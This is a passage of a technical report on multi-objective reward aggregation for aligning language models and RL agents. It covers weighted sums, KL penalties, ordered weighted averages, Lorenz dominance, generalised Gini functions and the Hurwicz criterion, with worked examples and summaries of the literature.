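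On a curved front, a Pareto optimal point may maximise a weighted sum only when one of the weights is zero. The front $v_2 = 1 - v_1^3$ from the discussion of evenly spaced weights has such a point at (0, 1), since any positive weight on the first reward moves the optimum away from it. This cannot happen on a polytope, because its faces are flat. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with randomised policies, the Pareto optimal policies are exactly the optima of weighted sums with strictly positive weights, and the weakly Pareto optimal policies are exactly the optima with non-negative weights.

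If only deterministic policies are allowed, every optimum under strictly positive weights is still Pareto optimal, but a Pareto optimal policy may not be the optimum under any weights. Qiu and colleagues show this with a choice among four actions that score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The fourth action is Pareto optimal among the four. But a mixture of 30% of the first action and 70% of the second averages (0.65, 0.35), which is just as good on the first objective and better on the second. As with D, one of the two actions in the mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than the fourth under any weights.

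### One weight, many solutions

Convexity guarantees that some weights make each Pareto optimal policy an optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer can use them to select that policy. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). If a policy takes the second action with probability $p$, it averages

$$(0.2 + 0.6p,\ \ 0.8 - 0.6p).$$

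The front is a straight line, and every value of $p$ gives a Pareto optimal policy. With weight $w$ on the first reward, the weighted sum is

$$0.8 - 0.6w + 0.6(2w-1)\,p.$$

If $w$ is above 0.5, the sum rises with $p$, so the optimal policy always takes the second action. If $w$ is below 0.5, it always takes the first. At exactly 0.5, $p$ has no effect and every policy is optimal, so a user who wants $p = 0.7$ cannot choose a weight that makes it the only optimum. The four-policy example has the same problem once the developer permits mixing. Equal weights make (5, 5) optimal, along with A, B and every other mixture of the two.

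Any polytope has this problem, because almost every choice of weights selects a corner. Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums often find few of the available trade-offs. The first is that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which reach only the corners. The second is that the weights needed to reach the rest of a face are impossible to use in practice. The slightest numerical error moves the optimum to a corner, and even with the exact weights, the algorithm returns an arbitrary point on the face.

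By the convexity theorem, solving the problem for every choice of weights finds the whole Pareto set if the solver returns every optimum for each choice. A solver that returns only one can miss part of it. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) train one network that takes a set of weights and outputs the parameters of a robot's policy. They cite Lu and colleagues to justify using linear weights, and infer that solving for every choice of weights finds the whole Pareto set. Their network returns only one optimum for each choice, so on a flat face it would miss almost everything between the corners.

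Qiu and colleagues prefer the Chebyshev function, whose weights can select individual points on a flat front. The usual training objective for language models already includes another remedy.

### How a KL penalty separates the solutions

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective for aligning a language model as a weighted sum of average rewards minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With a KL penalty, each set of weights has only one optimum. Two different policies cannot both be optimal, because an even mixture of them would have the average of their rewards but a penalty smaller than their average penalty, and so would score higher than either.

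In the two-action example, suppose the reference policy takes each action half the time. By the closed formula for the optimum, the probability of the action scoring (0.8, 0.2) is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.6\,(2w-1)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 0.1$, the results are:

| $w$ | $p$ | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | (0.34, 0.66) |
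| 0.5 | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | (0.66, 0.34) |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | (0.75, 0.25) |

Each weight now selects one point, and the point moves smoothly along the front as the weight changes. The user who wants $p = 0.7$ can get it with a weight of about 0.57.

The strength of the penalty determines how finely $w$ controls $p$. With $\beta = 0.01$, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 takes $p$ from 0.23 to 0.77, so the weight needs careful tuning. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is easy to tune, but $p$ stays between 0.35 and 0.65 even at the most extreme weights.

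The reference policy also matters. At $w = 0.5$ the two actions have the same weighted reward, so the optimal policy has the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy took the second action 99% of the time, equal weights would leave $p$ at 0.99. With $\beta = 0.1$, the developer would have to lower $w$ to about 0.12 to get an even split. The weights therefore describe a trade-off only for a particular reference policy and $\beta$.

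In this example the optimal policy stays Pareto optimal despite the penalty, because every mixture of the two actions is on the front. The penalty moves the optimum below the front when some responses are worse than a mixture of others. In the earlier example with four responses and equal weights, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives C and D about a third of the probability between them, so its average scores are (5.28, 4.27). These add up to 9.55, whereas points on the front add up to 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the average is about (5.01, 4.99), almost on the front.

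Lu and colleagues propose a similar remedy for agents that act over many steps. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. They prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one optimal objective vector, which changes continuously with the weights. Their algorithm uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, as the function. With finitely many actions, adding entropy is equivalent to adding a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

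They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, training each method five times. It earned more weighted reward, averaged over randomly chosen weights, than earlier methods that used weighted sums without the entropy term. It was also much more consistent between runs than the strongest comparable method. These results support the claim that the entropy term makes training more stable. The results are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds the trade-offs between corners, because for any weights, some corner achieves the highest weighted sum, so a method could score well by finding only corners. On one robot, the largest entropy weight they tried, 0.8, lowered final performance.

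### What this means for language models

A language model normally samples its responses, so it is a randomised policy. Generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time doesn't restrict it in principle, because suitable next-token probabilities can produce any probabilities over complete responses. If the network could represent any such policy and the developer cared only about average scores, the achievable set would have no dent. Adding the KL penalty would not create a dent, since the penalty for a mixture of two policies is never higher than the average of their separate penalties. Under these conditions, a dented front cannot explain why a weighted sum produces lopsided models. More likely explanations are poorly chosen weights, a front so flat that small changes in the weights have large effects, or failed training.

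Deterministic decoding, in which the model always gives its most likely response, violates the first condition. In the two-action example with $w = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sampling gives average rewards of (0.66, 0.34), but always taking the likelier action gives (0.8, 0.2). A developer who trains with sampling and deploys without it can therefore lose the compromise reached in training. Lowering the sampling temperature also shifts the balance towards the likelier action, and halving it raises $p$ from 0.77 to 0.92.

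The problem is smaller when the scores are averages over many prompts. A deterministic model can give an A-like response to half of the prompts and a B-like response to the other half, and still average (5, 5). If the prompts differ, their best responses change at different weights, so as the developer raises the weight on helpfulness, the optimal model switches to more helpful responses on a few prompts at a time and its average scores change gradually. Gaps remain in the front, but they shrink as the number of prompts grows, because each prompt contributes less to the average. Variety among the prompts also makes long flat stretches less likely, since these require many prompts to switch at the same weight.

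The convexity theorems are also limited because they cover the set of all possible policies. A network of limited size can represent only some policies, and it may not be able to represent a mixture of two of them. For example, the robot policies of Shu and colleagues draw each action from a single bell curve. Such a policy cannot steer sharply left half the time and sharply right half the time without often going straight ahead.

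Finally, average scores may not be what the developer cares about. An even mixture of A and B averages (5, 5), but every user gets a response that scores 1 on one of the rewards. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, however good the average outcome. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average in areas such as autonomous driving. If each response has to be balanced, mixing A with B is no substitute for C, which may be the best of the four.

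## Ordered weighted averages

No linear weighting selects C from the four policies, although C may be the best choice if every response has to be balanced. An ordered weighted average (OWA) can select C. It assigns weights to ranks, such as the worst or second-worst score, rather than to named objectives such as helpfulness.

### Sorting the scores and weighting the ranks

Ronald Yager introduced the function in 1988 for decisions with several criteria. The calculation has two steps. Sort the scores from worst to best, and write $v_{(1)}$ for the worst and $v_{(m)}$ for the best. Then multiply each sorted score by the weight for its rank and add the results:

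$$\mathrm{OWA}_w(v) = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \dots + w_m v_{(m)}.$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. D scores (7, 2), which sorts to (2, 7), so weights of 0.7 on the worse score and 0.3 on the better one give 3.5. A policy scoring (2, 7) would also get 3.5.

Several familiar functions are special cases. Here they are for a response that scores 2, 5, 8 and 9 on four objectives:

| Function | Weights, worst rank first | Result |
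|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Mean of the two worst | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6 |
| Median | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 6.5 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9 |

For the mean of the $k$ worst scores, each of the first $k$ weights is $1/k$ and the rest are zero. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (Baak, Goerigk and colleagues, 2023) identifies this case with conditional value at risk, a measure of bad outcomes common in finance. It also notes that the Hurwicz criterion is the case where only the worst and best ranks have weight.

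Fodor, Marichal and Roubens, in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*, prove that OWAs are the only functions with the following four properties. Swapping the scores of two objectives doesn't change the result. Raising a score never lowers the result. If all the scores are equal, the result equals them. If two lists of scores are both sorted from worst to best, the result for their sum is the sum of their results, so an OWA behaves like an ordinary weighted sum as long as the ranking of the objectives stays the same.

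Some papers apply the first weight to the worst score and others to the best, so the same list of weights can have opposite effects. In this report, the first weight always applies to the worst score.

### Falling and rising weights

Whether an OWA can select unsupported points depends on the direction of its weights. Suppose they fall from the worst rank to the best, so that $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_m$. Then

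$$\mathrm{OWA}_w(v) = \min_\sigma \sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over every way of assigning the weights to the objectives. To see why, take any assignment that puts a larger weight $t$ on a higher score $b$ and a smaller weight $s$ on a lower score $a$. Swapping the two weights changes the sum by

$$(ta + sb) - (sa + tb) = -(t-s)(b-a),$$

which is negative. Repeated swaps keep lowering the sum until the largest weight is on the worst score, the second largest on the second worst, and so on. That assignment is the OWA, so no other assignment gives a lower sum.

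A minimum of weighted sums is concave. At the midpoint of two vectors, each weighted sum equals the average of its values at the two vectors, and each of those values is at least the minimum at that vector. The minimum at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of the two minimums. Baak and colleagues prove the corresponding result for scores that are costs, in which case the function is convex.

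On the chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, all the vectors with a given weighted sum lie on one straight line, while those with a given OWA lie on two straight segments that meet where the scores are equal. With falling weights, this corner points towards the origin, so it can touch a point in a dent that a straight line would miss.

If the weights rise from the worst rank to the best, the OWA puts the largest weight on the best score, the second largest on the second best, and so on. The reverse swaps, which move a larger weight from a lower score to a higher one, raise the sum until they reach this assignment, so the OWA is the maximum over all the assignments. Let $v^*$ be an achievable vector with the highest OWA, and let $\sigma$ be an assignment that gives the maximum at $v^*$. For any other achievable vector $v$,

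$$\sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i \;\le\; \mathrm{OWA}_w(v) \;\le\; \mathrm{OWA}_w(v^*) \;=\; \sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}\, v^*_i.$$

So $v^*$ also maximises an ordinary weighted sum. Rising weights therefore don't let the developer reach any solution that a weighted sum could not. With three or more rewards, the weights can also rise and then fall, as they do for the median, and neither argument applies.

Every optimum of an OWA with strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal, because improving any score raises the result. If some ranks have zero weight, an optimum may be only weakly Pareto optimal. The minimum, for example, gives (4, 4) and (4, 6) the same value.

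### When the compromise wins

For the four policies, let $p$ be the weight on the worse of the two scores and $1-p$ the weight on the better one.

| Policy | OWA | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $9 - 8p$ | 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| C | $4$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | $7 - 5p$ | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |

C beats A and B when $p$ is above 0.625 and beats D when $p$ is above 0.6, so it wins whenever $p$ is above 0.625. Falling weights, which favour the worse score, are not enough to make C win. At $p = 0.6$, for example, A and B still win.

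D never has the highest score, because it beats A only when $p$ is above 2/3, and C scores higher than D there. D comes closest at $p = 5/8$, where A, B and C tie at 4 and D gets 3.875.

Below 5/8, A and B tie for first place because the function treats helpfulness and harmlessness the same. An optimiser could return either policy, even though the two are very different. A linear weighting would let the developer choose between them.

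If the developer permits randomised policies, the front is the straight line from A to B. A point on it scores $(5+t,\, 5-t)$, and its OWA is

$$5 - (2p-1)\,|t|.$$

Any $p$ above 0.5 makes (5, 5) the only optimum. Equal linear weights make every point on the line optimal, so an OWA can single out (5, 5) here, which a linear sum cannot do even with perfect optimisation. However, (5, 5) is the only point an OWA can single out, so no $p$ works for a user who wants the mixture that scores (7.4, 2.6). The calculation assumes that the developer averages the scores over responses before sorting them. Sorting each response's scores first would bring back the comparison in the table.

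### Lorenz vectors

Why an OWA can select C but not D becomes clearer if we replace each policy's scores with running totals. The Lorenz vector of $v$ lists the worst score, the sum of the two worst, and so on up to the total:

$$L(v) = \big(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)} + v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(m)}\big).$$

An OWA is a weighted sum of these entries. Setting $w_{m+1} = 0$,

$$\mathrm{OWA}_w(v) = \sum_{k=1}^m (w_k - w_{k+1})\, L_k(v).$$

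The new weights are non-negative exactly when the original weights never increase from the worst score to the best. For two rewards, with original weight $p$ on the worse score, the formula is $(2p-1)$ times the worse score plus $(1-p)$ times the total.

| Policy | Scores | Worse score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (9, 1), (1, 9) | 1 | 10 |
| D | (7, 2) | 2 | 9 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |

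C is now at one end of the front, where a weighted sum can select it. D lies between the ends, in a dent. Averaging the Lorenz vectors of A and C with weights of 60% and 40% gives (2.2, 9.2), which beats D's (2, 9) on both entries. An OWA therefore has the same limitation as a linear weighted sum, but it applies to the Lorenz vectors instead of the original scores. If D scored 2.5 for harmlessness instead of 2, its Lorenz vector would be (2.5, 9.5), and the OWA would select D for $p$ between 4/7 and 2/3. No linear weighted sum would select D even then, because mixtures of A and B would still beat it.

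Economists use Lorenz vectors to compare distributions of income. One vector Lorenz dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high on every entry and higher on at least one. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) explains the idea through transfers from a higher score to a lower one. Moving four points turns (14, 6) into (10, 10), which has the same total and is more equal. The vector (11, 11) Lorenz dominates (12, 9) because moving one point turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and (11, 11) has the same first score and a higher second score. In general, one vector Lorenz dominates another exactly when a series of such transfers and increases in individual scores leads from the second to the first.

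If one vector Lorenz dominates another, every OWA with positive, strictly decreasing weights ranks the dominating vector higher, because the OWA puts a positive weight on every entry of the Lorenz vector. If neither vector dominates the other, the ranking depends on the weights.

Lorenz dominance can rule out most of a Pareto front. In an example from Perny and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses which of two objectives receives a reward, and the reward doubles after each choice. Ten choices have 1,024 possible results, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0), all of them Pareto optimal. Only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are Lorenz optimal. In a variant with different rewards, however, the number of Lorenz-optimal results also grows exponentially with the number of choices.

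A Lorenz-optimal policy does not have to be a compromise, either. A and B are Lorenz optimal despite their scores of 1, because no other policy has as high a total.

### Beyond the worst score

With more than two rewards, an OWA can also distinguish between options that have the same worst score. A common alternative maximises the worst score and adds a small multiple of the average to break ties:

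$$\min_i a_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_i a_i.$$

In *Reference Point Method with Importance Weighted Partial Achievements*, Ogryczak shows how this can go wrong. Seven options are scored on six criteria, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest acceptable level and 1 is the user's target. Options S1 to S5 each score 1.2 on four of the first five criteria and 0.3 on the other. S6 scores 1.0 on each of the first five criteria. All six options score 0.3 on the sixth criterion.

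| Option | Sorted scores | Total | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S5 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.525 |
| S6 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.650 |
| S7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.350 |

Every option has a worst score of 0.3, so the average decides, and it favours S1 to S5 over the more balanced S6. The OWA has weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and it picks S6 because of its much better second-worst score. (Ogryczak prints 0.305 for S7, but the weights give 0.35. The winner is the same.)

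The formula with the small average is an OWA that gives the same weight to every rank after the worst. This makes no difference with two rewards, because only one rank is left, but with six, a gain on the second-worst score counts only as much as an equal gain on the best.

Ogryczak (2010), in *Ordered weighted enhancement of preference modeling in the reference point method*, adds an argument about consistency that also applies to these figures. Without S7, all the options have the same score on the sixth criterion, so it should not affect the choice. If we drop that criterion, S6 has a worst score of 1.0 and the others have 0.3, so the formula with the small average picks S6. When we restore the criterion, the formula picks a different option.

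S6 is also an unsupported point. An even mixture of S1 to S5 averages 1.02 on each of the first five criteria and 0.3 on the sixth. So if any of the first five criteria has positive weight, at least one of S1 to S5 has a higher weighted sum than S6. If all the weight is on the sixth criterion, S7 has the highest weighted sum.

### Scales and the importance of objectives

An OWA compares scores on different objectives directly, so they need a common scale with a common zero. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score wouldn't affect the choice under a linear weighted sum, but it changes the OWA's choice here. With $p = 0.75$, C wins with 4 before the shift. After it, D scores (7, 7) and wins with 7, ahead of A with 6.75 and C with 5.25. The zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so for an OWA to be meaningful, the developer must first decide which scores on the different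 objectives are equally good.

One solution is to measure how far each score falls below the best value attainable on that objective. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011), in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, call these shortfalls regrets and minimise an OWA of them, with the most weight on the largest. With or without the extra 5 points, C's regrets are 5 and 5 and D's are 2 and 7, so a weight of 0.75 on the larger regret means C is preferred both times. The units still matter, because doubling one reward doubles its regrets.

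Some objectives may matter more than others even when all scores are on a common scale, and an OWA can't account for this. Multiplying each score by an importance factor before sorting can change which score counts as the worst. The weighted OWA (WOWA), introduced by Vicenç Torra in 1997, keeps the original scores and ranking. It has one set of weights, $w$, for ranks and another, $q$, for the importance of named objectives. Each set adds up to 1.

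Ogryczak gives an example with score vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) and rank weights of 0.9 for the lower score and 0.1 for the higher. A plain OWA gives both vectors 1.1. If the first objective is three times as important as the second, so that the importance weights are $q = (0.75, 0.25)$, we can count the first score three times and the second once.

| Scores | With copies, sorted | Mean of worst half | Mean of best half | WOWA |
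|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.55 |

The WOWA is 0.9 times the mean of the worst half plus 0.1 times the mean of the best half. It favours (2, 1), which is better on the more important objective.

The general definition works for any importance weights. Let $w^*$ be the function that starts at 0 and joins the points $(k/m,\ w_1 + \dots + w_k)$ with straight lines, and let $Q_k$ be the total importance of the objectives with the $k$ worst scores. The weight on the $k$-th worst score is then

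$$\omega_k = w^*(Q_k) - w^*(Q_{k-1}), \qquad Q_0 = 0.$$

This gives an ordinary weighted sum with weights $q$ when all the rank weights are equal, and an ordinary OWA when all the objectives are equally important.

Of the seven options, S6 still scores highest, at 0.825, when the importance weights are 4/12, 3/12, 2/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. When the sixth criterion has a weight of 7/12, S7 scores highest, at 0.5125, because it is the only option that does well on that criterion.

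In another example, a telecommunications company chooses among five billing systems. Systems A and C both have a worst score of 0.33, A on operating costs and C on the warranty period, which is a third as important as operating costs. The formula with the small average ranks A first because its total is higher, 4.50 to 4.27. The WOWA ranks C first, with 0.56 to A's 0.47.

For the four policies, importance weights can break the tie between A and B, but D still never wins. If a WOWA gives harmlessness a weight of $u$ when it is the worse score, A gets $9 - 8u$, D gets $7 - 5u$ and C gets 4. These are the same formulas as before, with $u$ in place of $p$.

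### Finding the optimum

The sorting step makes an OWA awkward to optimise, because the ranking can change whenever the scores do. One solution is to use the minimum over all assignments of weights, but six rewards already have 720 assignments. Ogryczak uses a more compact form based on the Lorenz vector. The sum of the $k$ worst scores is

$$L_k(v) = \max_t \Big[\,k t - \sum_i \max(0,\ t - v_i)\Big].$$

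For example, with $k = 1$ and D's scores of 7 and 2, the bracket rises with $t$ until it reaches 2 at $t = 2$. It stays at 2 until $t = 7$, because each increase in $t$ adds as much to the first term as to the sum being subtracted, and then it falls. The maximum is therefore 2, D's worst score.

This gives a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve efficiently:

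$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_k (w_k - w_{k+1})\Big(k t_k - \sum_i d_{ik}\Big) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & d_{ik} \ge t_k - v_i, \quad d_{ik} \ge 0, \quad v \text{ achievable.}
\end{aligned}$$

Each $d_{ik}$ is the amount by which score $i$ falls short of $t_k$. With six rewards, the formulation adds only 42 variables. The last constraint must also be linear, as it is for a small decision process described by its occupancy measures.

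The method needs falling weights, because otherwise some of the coefficients $w_k - w_{k+1}$ are negative and the program no longer computes the right sums. Baak and colleagues prove that, for linear problems, an efficient algorithm exists when the weights favour the worst outcomes, but the problem is NP-hard when they favour the best. No efficient algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and in this case even a good approximation is hard to find. The difficulty comes from having many rewards. With two, a developer can solve two weighted sums, one for each assignment of the weights, and keep the better result. Even with falling weights and only two sets of costs, finding the best OWA is NP-hard if the choices are discrete, such as routes through a network.

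### Generalised Gini functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an OWA with positive, strictly decreasing weights is usually called a "generalised Gini function", after John Weymark's work on measures of inequality. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) used it to treat several users fairly, with one reward for each user. They adapted the standard algorithms DQN, which learns the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly.

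The modified versions of A2C and PPO estimate the policy's average result on each objective, give the largest weight to the worst, and take an ordinary training step on the resulting weighted sum. The weights change whenever the ranking of the objectives changes. In the experiments, each objective had half the weight of the next-worse one. With two objectives, the worse one gets a weight of 2/3, which is just enough to select C from the four policies.

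They tested the algorithms on protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights that serve four roads, and sharing a data centre's bandwidth among 16 computers. In each case, the adapted algorithms got higher Gini scores than the originals and more equal results across users, though the average was usually somewhat lower.

The original algorithms maximised the plain average, so the experiments don't show whether other linear weights would have done as well. In theory, suitable weights should exist, because the set achievable with randomised policies is convex. The Gini function has an advantage in that setting because maximising it gives a balanced policy without a search for those weights and can select a single point on a flat front.

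Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce policies for many weightings. They adapt Envelope, an existing method that does this for linear weighted sums, by replacing the sum with a Gini function. A second version also gives the network the rewards collected so far, and a third also randomises its actions. The table shows each method's hypervolume, averaged over five runs. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's policies cover.

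| Method | Species ($10^4$) | Gathering resources ($10^5$) | Web advertising ($10^9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini function | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| With past rewards | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| With past rewards and randomising | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Replacing the sum lowered the hypervolume slightly in all three tasks. The improvements came from the other two changes, and in web advertising the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. However, hypervolume doesn't measure balance. On the Gini score, the new methods scored better than Envelope in every task.

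The paper also states that the best policy under a Gini function always belongs to the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are optimal for some linear weights. This is true if the developer can mix policies freely. But without mixing, only A and B of the four policies are in that set, while C has the highest Gini score for any $p$ above 5/8. The proof finds a linear optimum for each assignment of the weights separately, but the Gini function takes the minimum over all assignments for a single policy. The paper acknowledges that its method may miss dented parts of the front.

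*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making a trained policy fairer without retraining it. The method trains a separate network to estimate how much each action will add to the Gini score. At run time, the method multiplies the policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with this estimate, much as the optimum under a KL penalty reweights a reference policy. The network needs the rewards collected so far as input because they affect which action is best, as they do under the worse-of-two rule.

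In one of the tests, an agent harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds. These are averages over five runs:

| Policy | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO adjusted at run time | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C trained on the Gini function | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN trained on the Gini function | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

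The adjustment raised the total, but about 90% of the total still came from one crop. Only PPO trained on the Gini function found a compromise, and its total was almost a third lower than ordinary PPO's. A2C and DQN trained on the same kind of function still neglected the worst crop almost completely, so a function that rewards balance doesn't guarantee that training will find a balanced policy.

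Another approach avoids rank weights and looks for all the Lorenz-optimal policies. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method called Pareto Conditioned Networks. The network receives the current situation and a desired objective vector, and it learns by imitating past attempts that achieved similar vectors. The original method keeps the attempts closest to the Pareto front, and the new one keeps those closest to the Lorenz-optimal vectors. This search could in principle find D, which is Lorenz optimal although no OWA selects it.

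They tested the method on planning a transport line through Xi'an or Amsterdam. They divided each city into 2 to 10 groups by house prices, and each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line served. In Xi'an, the new method did better than the original on a measure combining total reward and equality, regardless of the number of groups. The original covered the range of trade-offs better when there were few groups, but fell behind as the number grew. The original produced fewer than ten policies for up to three groups and more than sixty for ten groups, while the basic version of the new method always produced fewer than ten.

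Michailidis and colleagues also noticed that Lorenz dominance can keep very unequal results. For example, neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) dominates the other. Two further versions of their method therefore steer the search towards a single reference point. The first uses the average of the Lorenz-optimal vectors found so far. The second takes the vector with the highest total and divides that total equally among the groups. With more than five groups, the second version served a wide range of preferences better, but with more than six it also returned far more policies, almost as many as the original method.

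## The Hurwicz pessimism-optimism criterion

The Hurwicz criterion is the OWA that puts weight only on the worst and best scores. For a degree of optimism $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it gives an objective vector the value

$$H_\alpha(v) = \alpha \max_i v_i + (1-\alpha) \min_i v_i.$$

The criterion equals the minimum at $\alpha = 0$ and the maximum at $\alpha = 1$. Some papers put $\alpha$ on the worst score, which reverses its meaning. With three or more rewards, the criterion behaves very differently from OWAs with falling weights.

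### Decisions without probabilities

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in 1951 for decisions in which there is too little evidence to assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. A farmer might know what each crop would earn in a dry year and in a wet year, but not how likely either is. Each option has one payoff per state, and only one state will occur.

Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, explain how the formula follows from the price $f(l,u)$ that somebody would pay for a gain that could be anything between $l$ and $u$. The price must lie between $l$ and $u$, and it must never fall when $l$ or $u$ rises. The price of two unrelated gains together must equal the sum of their separate prices. A certain gain of $l$ is therefore worth $l$, and the uncertain gain is worth $l$ plus the price of a gain between 0 and $u-l$.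 The last two requirements make that price proportional to $u-l$, so

$$f(l,u) = l + \alpha(u-l) = \alpha u + (1-\alpha)l.$$

This derivation starts from a range, so it doesn't explain why somebody with a full list of payoffs should ignore those in the middle. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), this was what interested Hurwicz most. He found conditions under which only the extremes can matter, and later simplified the result with Kenneth Arrow. There are four conditions:

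1. Preferences are transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
2. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is strictly better in every state is strictly better overall.
3. Rearranging an option's payoffs among the states makes no difference.
4. If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states doesn't change the preference between the options.

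The options (8, 2, 2) and (2, 8, 8) each give the same payoff in the last two states, so we can merge those states and compare (8, 2) with (2, 8). These have the same payoffs in a different order, so the original options are equally good. Rearranging (2, 8, 8) gives (8, 2, 8), which is therefore as good as (8, 2, 2). The option (8, 2, 7) is at least as good as (8, 2, 2) and no better than (8, 2, 8), so all three are equally good. The same argument works for any third payoff between 2 and 8.

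The conditions don't determine the formula, since $\alpha$ could still vary with the size of the extremes. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) gives further conditions, due to John Milnor, that do. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, must not change the choice. And if an option stays among the best as the payoffs gradually approach their final values, it must also be among the best at those values.

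*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) gets a similar result without using states. It assumes that the decision-maker knows only the set of outcomes each action might have. It imposes two conditions. The first is that the best actions remain the best when other actions become unavailable. The second is that if every outcome of one action is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same new outcome to both must not reverse their order. For example, {2, 7} is at least as good as {2}, so adding 8 makes {2, 7, 8} at least as good as {2, 8}. Likewise, {8} is at least as good as {7, 8}, so adding 2 makes {2, 8} at least as good as {2, 7, 8}. The two sets are therefore equally good, and the 7 makes no difference.

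### Optimism about goals

When the scores are for different goals instead of different possible states, $\alpha$ measures how far the best score can make up for the worst. It doesn't measure optimism, because a policy that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gets both scores. With $\alpha = 0.25$, one extra point on the worst score is worth three on the best.

"Optimism" keeps its original meaning if the developer doesn't know which reward will matter. Suppose each user cares about only one reward, and the developer doesn't know how common each kind of user is. The rewards then act as states, and an optimist hopes that the user wants whatever the policy does best. Several estimates of one reward also resemble states, and for these *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives both the mean and the minimum as limits of a single pessimistic rule.

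Hurwicz's conditions are hard to justify for ordinary goals. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) assume that no information singles out any state, and don't presuppose a fixed list of states. But a developer has a fixed list of rewards and usually knows that some matter more than others.

The merging condition is the least plausible for rewards. Doing badly on both honesty and harmlessness is worse than doing badly on harmlessness alone, but the condition doesn't allow the two to be ranked that way. The condition makes sense for states because they can be divided arbitrarily, and splitting "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain" shouldn't affect the decision. It is also more reasonable when two rewards measure almost the same thing. A weighted sum would count their shared goal twice unless the developer adjusted the weights, whereas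 duplicating a reward never changes the Hurwicz score.

### Which policies can win

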